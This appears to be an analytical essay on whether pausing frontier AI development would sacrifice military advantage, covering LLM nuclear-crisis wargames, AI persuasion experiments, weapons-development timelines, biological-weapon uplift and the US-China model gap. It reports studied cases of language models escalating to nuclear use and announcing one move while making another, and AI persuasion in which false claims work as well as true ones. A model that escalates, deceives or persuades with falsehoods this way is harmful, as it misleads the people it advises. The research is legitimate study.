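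The models' inconsistency is more worrying for a commander, who still has to make the choice herself if the advice changes each time she asks. When the researchers asked the same question five times, with the options in a new order each time, the models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. Some variation is expected because the researchers used a setting that makes answers vary. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Some models also recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show whether any model has good judgement.

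A more capable model will not necessarily choose better. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes interpreting an adversary's intentions and signalling resolve as needing human insight and empathy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 test of 12 models in which stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices in simulations. Those models are now old, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

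### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne's study has received the most attention of this work. In it, three models played 21 games over 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could differ from the announcement.

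By Payne's count, the models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. They never chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, even when they were losing. Their most accommodating move was to send all forces back to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Nuclear threats rarely worked. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after nuclear use, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear-level moves, including signals that stopped short of use. After a side crossed the threshold for tactical use, opponents de-escalated 18 per cent of the time.

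GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models because they learned to exploit its restraint. When the scenario set a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight games.

The 95 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds. It is the share of games in which either side crossed the threshold, while individual models did so in 64 to 86 per cent of their games. Payne's scale also ranks a threat to destroy cities above a battlefield strike, so a model that made the threat without firing anything seems to count as having crossed. A rare choice is also more likely to occur at least once in a long game. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. This explains part of the difference between Payne's results and those of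 Jensen and colleagues.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step, but a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum, as the forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's own summary of the study, describes full-scale nuclear war as rare.

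The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. One scenario included a warning that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. A model that escalated under these conditions may simply have been playing to win. Payne's best reply is that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about alliances, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

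League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result with different rules. Their models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves in their own words instead of picking from a list. The models avoided war in the first version and in a second, in which one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which that side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to know whether the escalation in earlier studies came from the models or from the games.

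Another explanation, from Panda and Reddie, is that models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which contains a lot about threats and resolve but little about backing down or tolerating defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely appear in the training data. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

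I would add that such games are weak evidence about military skill too.

Claude Sonnet 4 won eight of its 12 games against the other two models, but nobody has shown that a model that wins under Payne's rules would also beat a human general.

### The limits of genius

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even a far better planner would win easy victories. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) considers a hypothetical AI that makes better and faster decisions than people. If he is right, the argument applies even more strongly to a model only somewhat better than today's.

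He first argues that intelligence cannot predict a random choice. Suppose Tarn can land troops on Orvia's northern or southern beach, and Orvia can defend only one of them. If Tarn's admiral tosses a coin, no planner, however intelligent, can guess the beach correctly more than half the time. Game theorists call choosing at random with set probabilities a mixed strategy. Intelligence helps only if the admiral has habits. If the admiral chooses the north 70 per cent of the time, a model that detects this can be right 70 per cent of the time by always guessing north.

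A good defence also limits what planning can achieve. Troops who spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time are very hard to break through, however good the attacker's plan. A model might find the route through their positions with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects losses to be heavy even on that route.

Finally, a brilliant plan is often a gamble. In 1940 Germany deceived France and Britain about where its main attack would come and sent its tanks through the Ardennes. If the Allied generals had realized this sooner and moved forces there, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. A better planner might have found the best gamble available to Germany, but its success would still have depended on how the Allies responded.

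Weisiger adds that a new military AI would probably have blind spots, which a determined enemy would look for. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games was a weakness of this kind.

### Where better planning could matter more

The coin toss protects Tarn's admiral only until he acts on it. Once he starts moving fuel and landing craft north, Orvia could use a model to connect scattered reports and infer his choice. Tarn can stage false preparations in the south, but these use up ships and fuel. Better analysis could therefore give Orvia an advantage even against an opponent who chooses at random.

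Much of a staff's work also deals with problems, such as weather and engine wear, that do not adapt to its plans as an opponent would. Suppose Orvia's navy makes 10,000 supply trips in a war and 90 per cent arrive on time. If a model's schedules raise that to 92 per cent, 200 more trips succeed. Nobody would notice the difference on a single trip, but over the whole war it is far larger than luck would explain. This is probably the best case for better planning, and it fits CSET's expectation of large gains in ammunition supply and flight scheduling. But only part of the gain would count against a pause, because existing models and ordinary scheduling software could provide some of it.

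If a planner raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent, a state that attempts 20 such operations can expect 12 successes instead of 10. That gain is worth having, but if the state stakes the war on one operation, it still has a 40 per cent chance of losing the war.

Weisiger accepts that AI would widen the gap between advanced militaries and those unprepared for modern war. But a strong state would probably beat an unprepared opponent in battle anyway, so better planning would mainly save lives, money and time. It would not solve the political problem that comes afterwards. Lack of military power was not why the United States failed to establish the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq.

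A weak state defending itself might gain more. A small army with few trained staff officers could use a model to do work it previously could not do. But it could do this with existing models, which a pause would not take away.

Relying on a model could also make a military's plans easier to predict, a risk that Weisiger does not discuss. If Tarn's staff plans with a model that anyone can download, Orvia can run the same model and see what it recommends. League and Dawson think that knowing which models an adversary uses could help predict its decisions. The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found would give Tarn some protection, but Orvia could ask the model a thousand times and learn which recommendations are most likely.

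### Changing people's opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. The study, first published in June and since extended with a follow-up, consists of four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

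The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. These debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
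| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

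The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

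This matters for the argument about a pause because existing models already write faster than anyone can read. In a typical conversation, the AI produced roughly 1,900 words, which would take most people about eight minutes to read. The next model can't gain much by writing more. It might choose better arguments or adapt them better to the listener, but the experiments compared AI with people and were not designed to measure that improvement.

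Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

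### From a conversation to a war

The participants had volunteered for a paid study and spent a median of 14 minutes in each conversation about policy. Tarn's government would have to reach people in Orvia who have not volunteered, through networks that Orvia's government can block. If it held such a conversation with 1 per cent of Orvia's adults and achieved the experiments' full effect, average opinion in Orvia would move by 0.13 points out of 100. That shift would shrink to about 0.02 points as the effect faded. Repeated conversations might work better, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research.

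Orvia's citizens would also hear from their own government, from neighbours and from relatives at the front. The experiments matched strangers with strangers, and an AI's advantage may not hold against people the listener already trusts. The stakes were also low, since giving away a few pence is very different from refusing to fight. In a dictatorship, even a large change in public opinion may not change what the government does.

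Weisiger argues that no message is so well written that it makes people act against their core interests. He also expects people who suspect enemy propaganda to resist more strongly. The experiments don't test the first claim, since hardly anyone's core interests depend on a British policy question. On the second claim, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But telling readers that a message came from an AI is a much milder warning than telling them it came from an enemy at war with their country.

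His first claim also has a large gap, because persuasion often works by changing what people believe their interests are. A soldier who becomes convinced that his unit is surrounded and that prisoners are treated well may surrender to save his life. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a model could help convince him. Tarn would still need a way to reach the soldier, and his officers would be telling him the opposite.

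Hackenburg and colleagues note that covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to converse with members of the public. This shows that states and other groups consider the method worth trying. Its effect is much harder to establish because nobody randomly assigns the targets of a real operation or surveys them before and after.

Persuasion is most likely to matter where a small change in opinion is enough. If an allied country is about to vote on letting Orvia's navy use its ports, and the vote is close, winning over 1 per cent of voters could decide the result, and they would need to stay persuaded only until polling day. Among participants who initially opposed the position under discussion, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. But Orvia could use the same models to argue its own side, and because the advantage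 comes largely from speed and volume, a slightly older model might work nearly as well.

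## Can a better model produce new weapons soon enough to matter?

Better planning and persuasion help a state get more from the forces it already has, but a new weapon could change what those forces can do. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the American research organisation RAND put this possibility first among five national security problems they expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level or greater intelligence across a wide range of mental tasks. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) said AGI might give the first country to get it a significant advantage through the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon". The other four problems are a shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI, help for non-experts who want to build weapons of mass destruction,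 AI systems that act independently of people, and instability caused by the race to develop AGI.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a program so good at finding and using flaws in an enemy's networks that the enemy could not retaliate with a cyberattack. Because the weapon is software, nobody has to build a factory for it. But the claim is narrower than the name suggests, since a nuclear power that could no longer launch cyberattacks would still have its missiles.

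He calls the arrival of AGI plausible and its pace "uncertain and hotly debated", and he gives no probability that it would produce such a weapon. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave three months later, adds another possible form of the weapon, tools that accurately predict how complex situations will turn out, and notes that no such tools existed. In a video for RAND, Mitre urged the government to research "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". His second problem counts against his first, because he thinks military history shows that adopting a technology matters more than being first to discover it.

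### From an idea to a weapon in service

Suppose that Orvia, in the invented war over its port, wants a small drone boat to clear Tarn's mines. It takes 30 weeks for researchers to find a sensor that can distinguish mines from rocks and for engineers to design the boat. The navy spends 25 weeks testing prototypes at sea and another 10 certifying that the boat is safe to handle and won't attack a ferry. A shipyard then needs 25 weeks to build the first 200 boats, and training their crews takes another 10, so Orvia has its weapon after 100 weeks.

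A better model makes research and design ten times faster. Those 30 weeks become 3, and the programme still takes 73. In general, if the part that AI accelerates takes a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. For Orvia, *s* is 0.3 and *k* is 10, so the gain is 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37 times. Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law.

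| Share of the time that AI accelerates | That part twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

Real programmes can spend even less of their time on the first design. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study by the former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler (2026), gives two examples. Lockheed won the contract for THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles, in 1992 and began testing it in 1995, but the Army did not have one in service until 2008. An instant first design would have saved at most 3 of those 16 years. The Navy awarded the contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. It flew a year later but was not cleared for operations until 2019.

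Design work continues during testing. THAAD failed its tests for years, and Lockheed blamed the failures on rushed development and poor quality control. A model could have shortened the testing too if it had found the faults before each launch. Only helping engineers finish a flawed design sooner might have saved no time.

### Where models already help

The best measurements of what happens when AI speeds up one stage of a longer job come from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that finish a line of code to agents that work alone.

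| What the researchers counted | Multiple after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. This is roughly what the bottleneck formula would predict if writing code were about 36 per cent of the work of producing a release. The rest includes reviewing the code, combining it with other people's and deciding whether it is ready.

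Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which AI's output *A* and human effort *H* combine at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, output at a stage is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Starting with *A* and *H* both at 1, doubling *A* raises output by 21 per cent. Further increases in *A* can never raise output more than 26 per cent above its starting level, because people become the bottleneck. The equal weights are an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple.

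The same pattern appears at later stages. The researchers found more new apps in the main app stores but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. In the open-source projects that *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) examined, the average number of pull requests opened rose from 5.1 to 6.3 after the projects adopted AI, while the number accepted fell from 4.1 to 3.9. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found 67 per cent more new public projects on GitHub than a year earlier, but cautions that this does not show how much more usable software exists or whether AI caused the rise.

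None of these studies covers military software, and Demirer and colleagues could not observe programs that companies write for their own use. Missile code probably needs more review than phone app code, which would make the bottleneck worse. But a military unit that writes a small tool for itself may not need a formal release.

For a pause, the important comparison is between one model and the next. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect on coding grew with each generation of tools and followed the launches of major models. The more recent *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) challenges this, using pull requests that name the Claude model involved, including those of 297 developers who had used Claude Fable 5. Developers choose their own models and may save the best one for the hardest work, which could hide a real improvement. Both findings could also be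 true if better models write more code but people review it no faster.

Mathematics has fewer such bottlenecks. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI warned that the results without these proofs could contain errors. A model's contribution is harder to determine in laboratory science. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

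Generous, Cook and Pruet, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, explain in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) why problems whose solutions are cheap to check matter to the military. They estimate that half a dozen mathematicians looking for a new way to break a code might spend a million dollars on one promising idea, while AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, a million dollars buys more than three million AI attempts, so the agents are the better buy even if each attempt is a million times less likely to succeed than the team's.

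This calculation works for code-breaking because a computer can test the answer immediately. It works much less well for a missile's heat shield, which someone has to make and fly. Generous and colleagues also list large advances in fields closer to weapons. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, and AI identified nearly 400,000 stable new compounds when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year. But these results came from specialised models of around 2023, not frontier language models, and turning a list of compounds into tank armour would take much more work.

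Writing in November 2025, the three knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They add that a country that had made one would keep it secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak reassurance.

### Production and countermeasures in Ukraine

Speeding up an early stage of a process can leave a military waiting for the later stages. Steckler cites an American intelligence official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude to Maven had raised it to 5,000. This is the clearest public claim about what a language model added to targeting, though it is one official's figure and not the result of a published test. If the official is right, Maven could process nearly 15 times as many targets a day as American forces struck on average in the first 38 days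 of the Iran war.

The war in Ukraine shows how many weapons may have to be produced. Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day. At that rate, a batch of 10,000 better drones would last little more than a day. Ukraine also uses thousands of air-defence missiles and millions of artillery shells a year. In 2023 the Pentagon started the Replicator programme to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds. Most were a model that costs about $100,000, whereas most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

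American officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy for its problems, and Steckler also blames the weakness of American industry. One manufacturer told him that drone parts cost "literally 100 times more" without Chinese components, which American rules restrict. A model could help an engineer design a motor that needs no Chinese parts, but it could not supply the batteries and refined minerals for a million drones.

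AI has improved the drones themselves. Steckler cites a 2025 study that found AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The strikes are still imprecise. A Ukrainian company sells $300 guidance modules with software that recognises a target and keeps the drone on course after it loses contact with its pilot. Models that reason in words are far too slow to make decisions on a small drone's computer.

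Each success also gives the enemy a reason to adapt. Both armies jam the radio link between drone and pilot, so a growing number of drones trail a fibre-optic cable that jamming can't affect. Soldiers set out inflatable and plywood decoys and wear cloaks that hide their body heat. Tarn may switch to a different kind of mine once it sees Orvia's drone boats at work. If it does so in ten weeks, the boats will have worked well for only ten weeks after a programme that took 73.

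Ukraine keeps up partly by testing less. Before 2022, testing and approving an unmanned system took one to two years; it now takes as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler. This approach works when a failed drone costs a few hundred dollars, but it would be reckless with a nuclear submarine.

If Orvia's navy cut its testing and certification from 35 weeks to 2, it would save 33 weeks, 6 more than the better model saved. It could do this during a pause. But the two changes reinforce each other. With quick testing, the better model shortens the programme from 67 weeks to 40, a speed-up of 1.68 times, compared with 1.37 times under the slower testing. An armed force that has already removed its other delays therefore gets a larger speed-up from a better model. This helps the security argument if the rival is the better organised of the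 two.

Training is harder to shorten. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Pilots who already fly fighter jets also need time. The United States agreed to send F-16s in May 2023, the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

Some weapons reach combat quickly. The American company SpektreWorks won a contract for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS in the summer of 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. The company may have had as few as 15 employees. It could skip much of the research because it had copied the Shahed, an Iranian drone already proven in war. A country that has fallen behind in AI would also copy existing weapons.

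### Could AI speed up the factories too?

People who expect AI to transform war can reply that the formula treats *s*, the share of the process that AI accelerates, as fixed. If AI also ran the tests, the factories and the training, that share could rise from 30 per cent to 90 per cent, and a tenfold speed-up of those stages would make the whole process 5.3 times faster. This is a good reply, but fitting decades of military progress into a few years, as Aschenbrenner describes, would need a speed-up of about ten times. Even if AI made every stage it touched instant, those stages would have to account for at least 90 per cent of the original time.

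Simulation would have to be good enough for officers to trust it in place of most live tests. American law requires the military to test weapons in the field under realistic combat conditions, though Congress could change that. The harder problem is knowing whether the simulation is accurate, because engineers can check it only against data from real tests and real fighting. An Army official said in 2024 that the service's data was in "pretty tough shape". The American Switchblade drone did poorly in Ukraine because its initial tests had not prepared it for Russian jamming. A simulation that left out the jamming would not have revealed the problem either.

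Factories would need robots that can cut, weld, wire and repair with little human help. The taxi company Waymo has over 500,000 hours of recorded driving from the places where its cars work, and it still uses remote human operators for difficult situations. A factory is more orderly than a street, so robots may learn to work there sooner. But existing factories would have to build the first of these robots at their existing pace. For now, AI is taking up some of the capacity that weapons makers need. A company that builds unmanned ships told Steckler that it competes with AI data centres for the same Caterpillar engines.

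Steckler argues that a major war would remove many of the political and bureaucratic delays, but the shortages of parts and trained people would remain. He fears that a country that waited for war to begin would be too late. That is a reason to build factories and train crews now, which a country could still do during a pause in model development.

The Los Alamos paper argues that slow production also makes it hard to replace weapons that AI has made vulnerable. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead usually takes a decade. If a rival's AI found a weakness in such a system next year, the country that owns it could not replace it in time. The paper recommends keeping a wide variety of ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery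 defeats them all.

Slow production therefore protects a country from new weapons that its rival has to build, but not from a discovery that can be used without building anything, such as a method for breaking codes. If the next model could find such a method and current models could not, a pause would lose the whole gain, as it would have with the hardest simulated network in the British tests. No one can say in advance whether such a method exists. Many other discoveries would need new equipment before they threatened anyone.

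New weapons may also be the wrong thing to worry about over a longer period. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes an OpenAI paper arguing that economic strength and general-purpose technology have historically mattered more than particular weapons in deciding which states dominate. If so, a long unilateral pause would weaken a country's military position mainly by slowing its science and growth. A pause of a few months would make almost no difference over that period.

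### Biological weapons and small groups

A terrorist group does not need a certified weapon, a production line or a trained army, so the delays that slow a state's programme offer much less protection against it. The third problem Mitre lists is that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor", explaining to non-experts the steps towards a dangerous weapon. He adds that building a weapon of mass destruction takes more than knowing how, but that technology is lowering the practical barriers too.

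The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested whether language models from mid-2025 helped 153 people with little laboratory experience carry out biological tasks. The groups with and without models did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole series of tasks, although the group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Very few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The models are more than a year old, and nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

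Developers' own assessments have become more worrying since then. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in the results of testing its own product, but the finding that the model could help went against that interest. This finding doesn't contradict the result from Hong and colleagues, because they tested novices and it concerns groups with money and skilled people.

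Help of this kind gives the leading country almost no advantage. A government with large laboratories already employs the experts a model would imitate, so those without experts gain most. An infectious disease would also spread to the country whose company trained the model. An opponent can threaten a state's territory and leaders in return, but a small group may have neither, or may hope that nobody identifies it.

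The risk also grows with the number of groups. Suppose 1,000 groups want to carry out such an attack and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If a better model doubles each group's chance, the total rises to about 86 per cent. A small amount of help to many groups can therefore be more dangerous than a large amount to one, although the numbers here are invented and far too high for the present.

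Supporters of a pause argue that each new model could put a terrible weapon within reach of more people, and that nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. A halt would give governments time to prepare and distribute medical countermeasures. Opponents reply that the danger would keep growing wherever development continued. Generous and colleagues think that preventing access to AI's insights "seems impossible at the moment", because safeguards are brittle, open models are close behind the best ones, and the United States can't control what other countries release. Opponents add that better models could help scientists develop vaccines and detect outbreaks sooner.

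Both sides have a point, and the effect of a pause depends largely on which developers stop. If only American companies paused, a terrorist could wait for an open Chinese model to surpass theirs. If every capable developer paused, he would have to use existing models, which vaccine makers could also keep using to counter him.

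## How much military advantage would a pause give up?

Most recent estimates put the best American language models six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. How much military advantage a pause would give up depends on how quickly each country's armed forces put new models to use, and on how well Chinese developers could advance without American models to copy.

### How large is the lead?

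Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single capability score, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In November 2026 Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The gap may be growing. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months after new curbs on renting chips and copying American models.

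Other reports describe a much smaller gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, and Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index. These percentages compare test scores, and a small difference in scores can correspond to a long delay. If one model answers 95 per cent of a test correctly and another answers 98 per cent, the last three points may have taken a year of research.

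The size of the gap also depends on the test. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese developers may be unintentionally preparing their models for the public tests. Private tests are probably the better guide for military use, because an armed force would use a model on secret data that no developer has seen.

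Estimates also differ in which models they compare. Epoch AI reports that, on its own score, the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many open models are Chinese, but the comparison is between open and closed models, not between countries, and some Chinese models are not public at all. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months before release, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's estimate that American models lead Chinese ones by an average of seven months.

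For hacking alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. That lag is at the upper end of the range AISI found for open models. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 on one test of finding flaws, but nobody had independently verified this when Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* reported it. British and American government testers found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

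Even a single score is uncertain. Epoch's estimate for Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, has a confidence range of 139.8 to 153.2 points. The range extends from below the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to above the score of GPT-5.2, released in December. That covers about ten months of American progress, which is more than most estimates of the lead.

### From a lead in models to a lead in the field

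A new model has no military effect on the day its developer finishes training it. Suppose the United States finishes a model today and China finishes an equally good one in six months. American forces take 24 months to turn the model into a working capability, and Chinese forces take 18. Both countries then have it in the field 24 months from now, and the American lead has disappeared. In general,

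lead in the field = lead in models + rival's absorption time − own absorption time

which here gives 6 + 18 − 24 = 0 months. These numbers are illustrative, because the real absorption times are not public.

A lead of months in AI models can matter militarily even if armed forces take years to absorb AI. If both countries took 24 months, a six-month lead in models would become a six-month lead in the field two years later. Slow absorption cancels a lead only when the leader is slower than its rival, so The Cipher Brief's claim that slow absorption makes a lead of months militarily meaningless is too strong.

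Armed forces may also adopt software at fixed intervals, so the effect of a delay depends on when it falls. Suppose a navy updates its planning system every January. If a six-month delay moves a model's release from February to August, the navy still adopts it the following January, as it would have without the delay. If the delay moves the release from November to May, the navy adopts the model a year late.

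The Pentagon can adopt a new model quickly for office work. GenAI.mil spread rapidly through the department, which is also trying AI in contracting, intelligence and logistics, MeriTalk reports. Replacing one model on that platform with a better one may take only weeks. Fielding a tested capability on a warship is much harder than giving a clerk a chatbot. Aaron Estes told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is moving from a prototype to trusted operational use, which requires clean data, secure computers, clear authority and older systems that can work with the new one. CSET found the same problem with data in ammunition supply. OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides access only through the cloud, so troops who lose their connection also lose the model. In March the Army announced a project to develop AI for use without a connection, but it is still at an early stage.

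According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, certifying a vendor and its model for the American military can take over a year, while the Chinese government speeds up deployment by reviewing models before their public release. That may give China a shorter absorption time, but the evidence is weak because quick approval of a commercial model does not show that the crew of a Chinese destroyer can use it any sooner.

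Militaries can probably adopt new models fastest in cyber operations, because a hacking team can start using one without waiting for ships to be built or people to be trained. The NSA was working with Mythos within months of its announcement. A lead in models may therefore translate almost fully into military advantage in cyber operations, but much less in fields where a weapon or a command system has to change first.

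### A six-month pause, with and without copying

Suppose the United States pauses for six months and China does not. If China advances independently, the next American model arrives six months late, at the same time as its Chinese equivalent. Chinese forces adopt their model faster and field it six months before American forces field theirs.

By contrast, a rival that could only copy would catch up with the last American model during the pause and then have nothing better to copy. The two countries would be level for a while. Once American development resumed, each new model would again reach the rival six months late, so the United States would lose its lead only temporarily.

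| Illustrative case | Lead in models (months) | Rival's absorption time | Own absorption time | Lead in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6 | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| Pause, rival advances independently | 0 | 18 | 24 | −6 |
| Pause holds the rival up by three months | 3 | 18 | 24 | −3 |
| Pause, rival only copies | 6 | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| Pause, independent rival, faster absorption at home | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

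In the last case, the United States makes up for the whole pause by cutting its absorption time from 24 months to 18. It could make the same cut without a pause and be six months ahead, so the pause still gives up six months of advantage.

China is somewhere between the two extremes. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP starts with computing power. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead, given how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. IFP estimates that distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. Chinese developers also save money by waiting for training data to become cheaper.

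American developers are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic believes its new safeguards have cut the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The safeguards hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses Claude to write software can still see the code and the steps Claude took, and can train another model on them. If the safeguards work, Chinese models will fall further behind for now, but their developers will also depend less on American releases, so an American pause will delay them less.

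ChinaTalk also considers a rule that lets laboratories keep building models but makes them wait longer to release each one. Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from, so the true gap would probably last and might widen. The armed forces need not wait for the public release, since the NSA already had access to Mythos when the public did not. Such a rule would protect the American military position better than a halt to development, but it would do less to address worries about what happens inside the laboratories.

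### The case that America can afford to slow down

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed argument that the United States would keep its lead despite pacing. Parrack assumes that pacing is a good idea for safety and asks how it would affect national security. One form of pacing he considers would limit the computing power companies use for research while people go on using AI. He argues that the United States' lead of several years in computing power matters much more than its lead of a few months in research.

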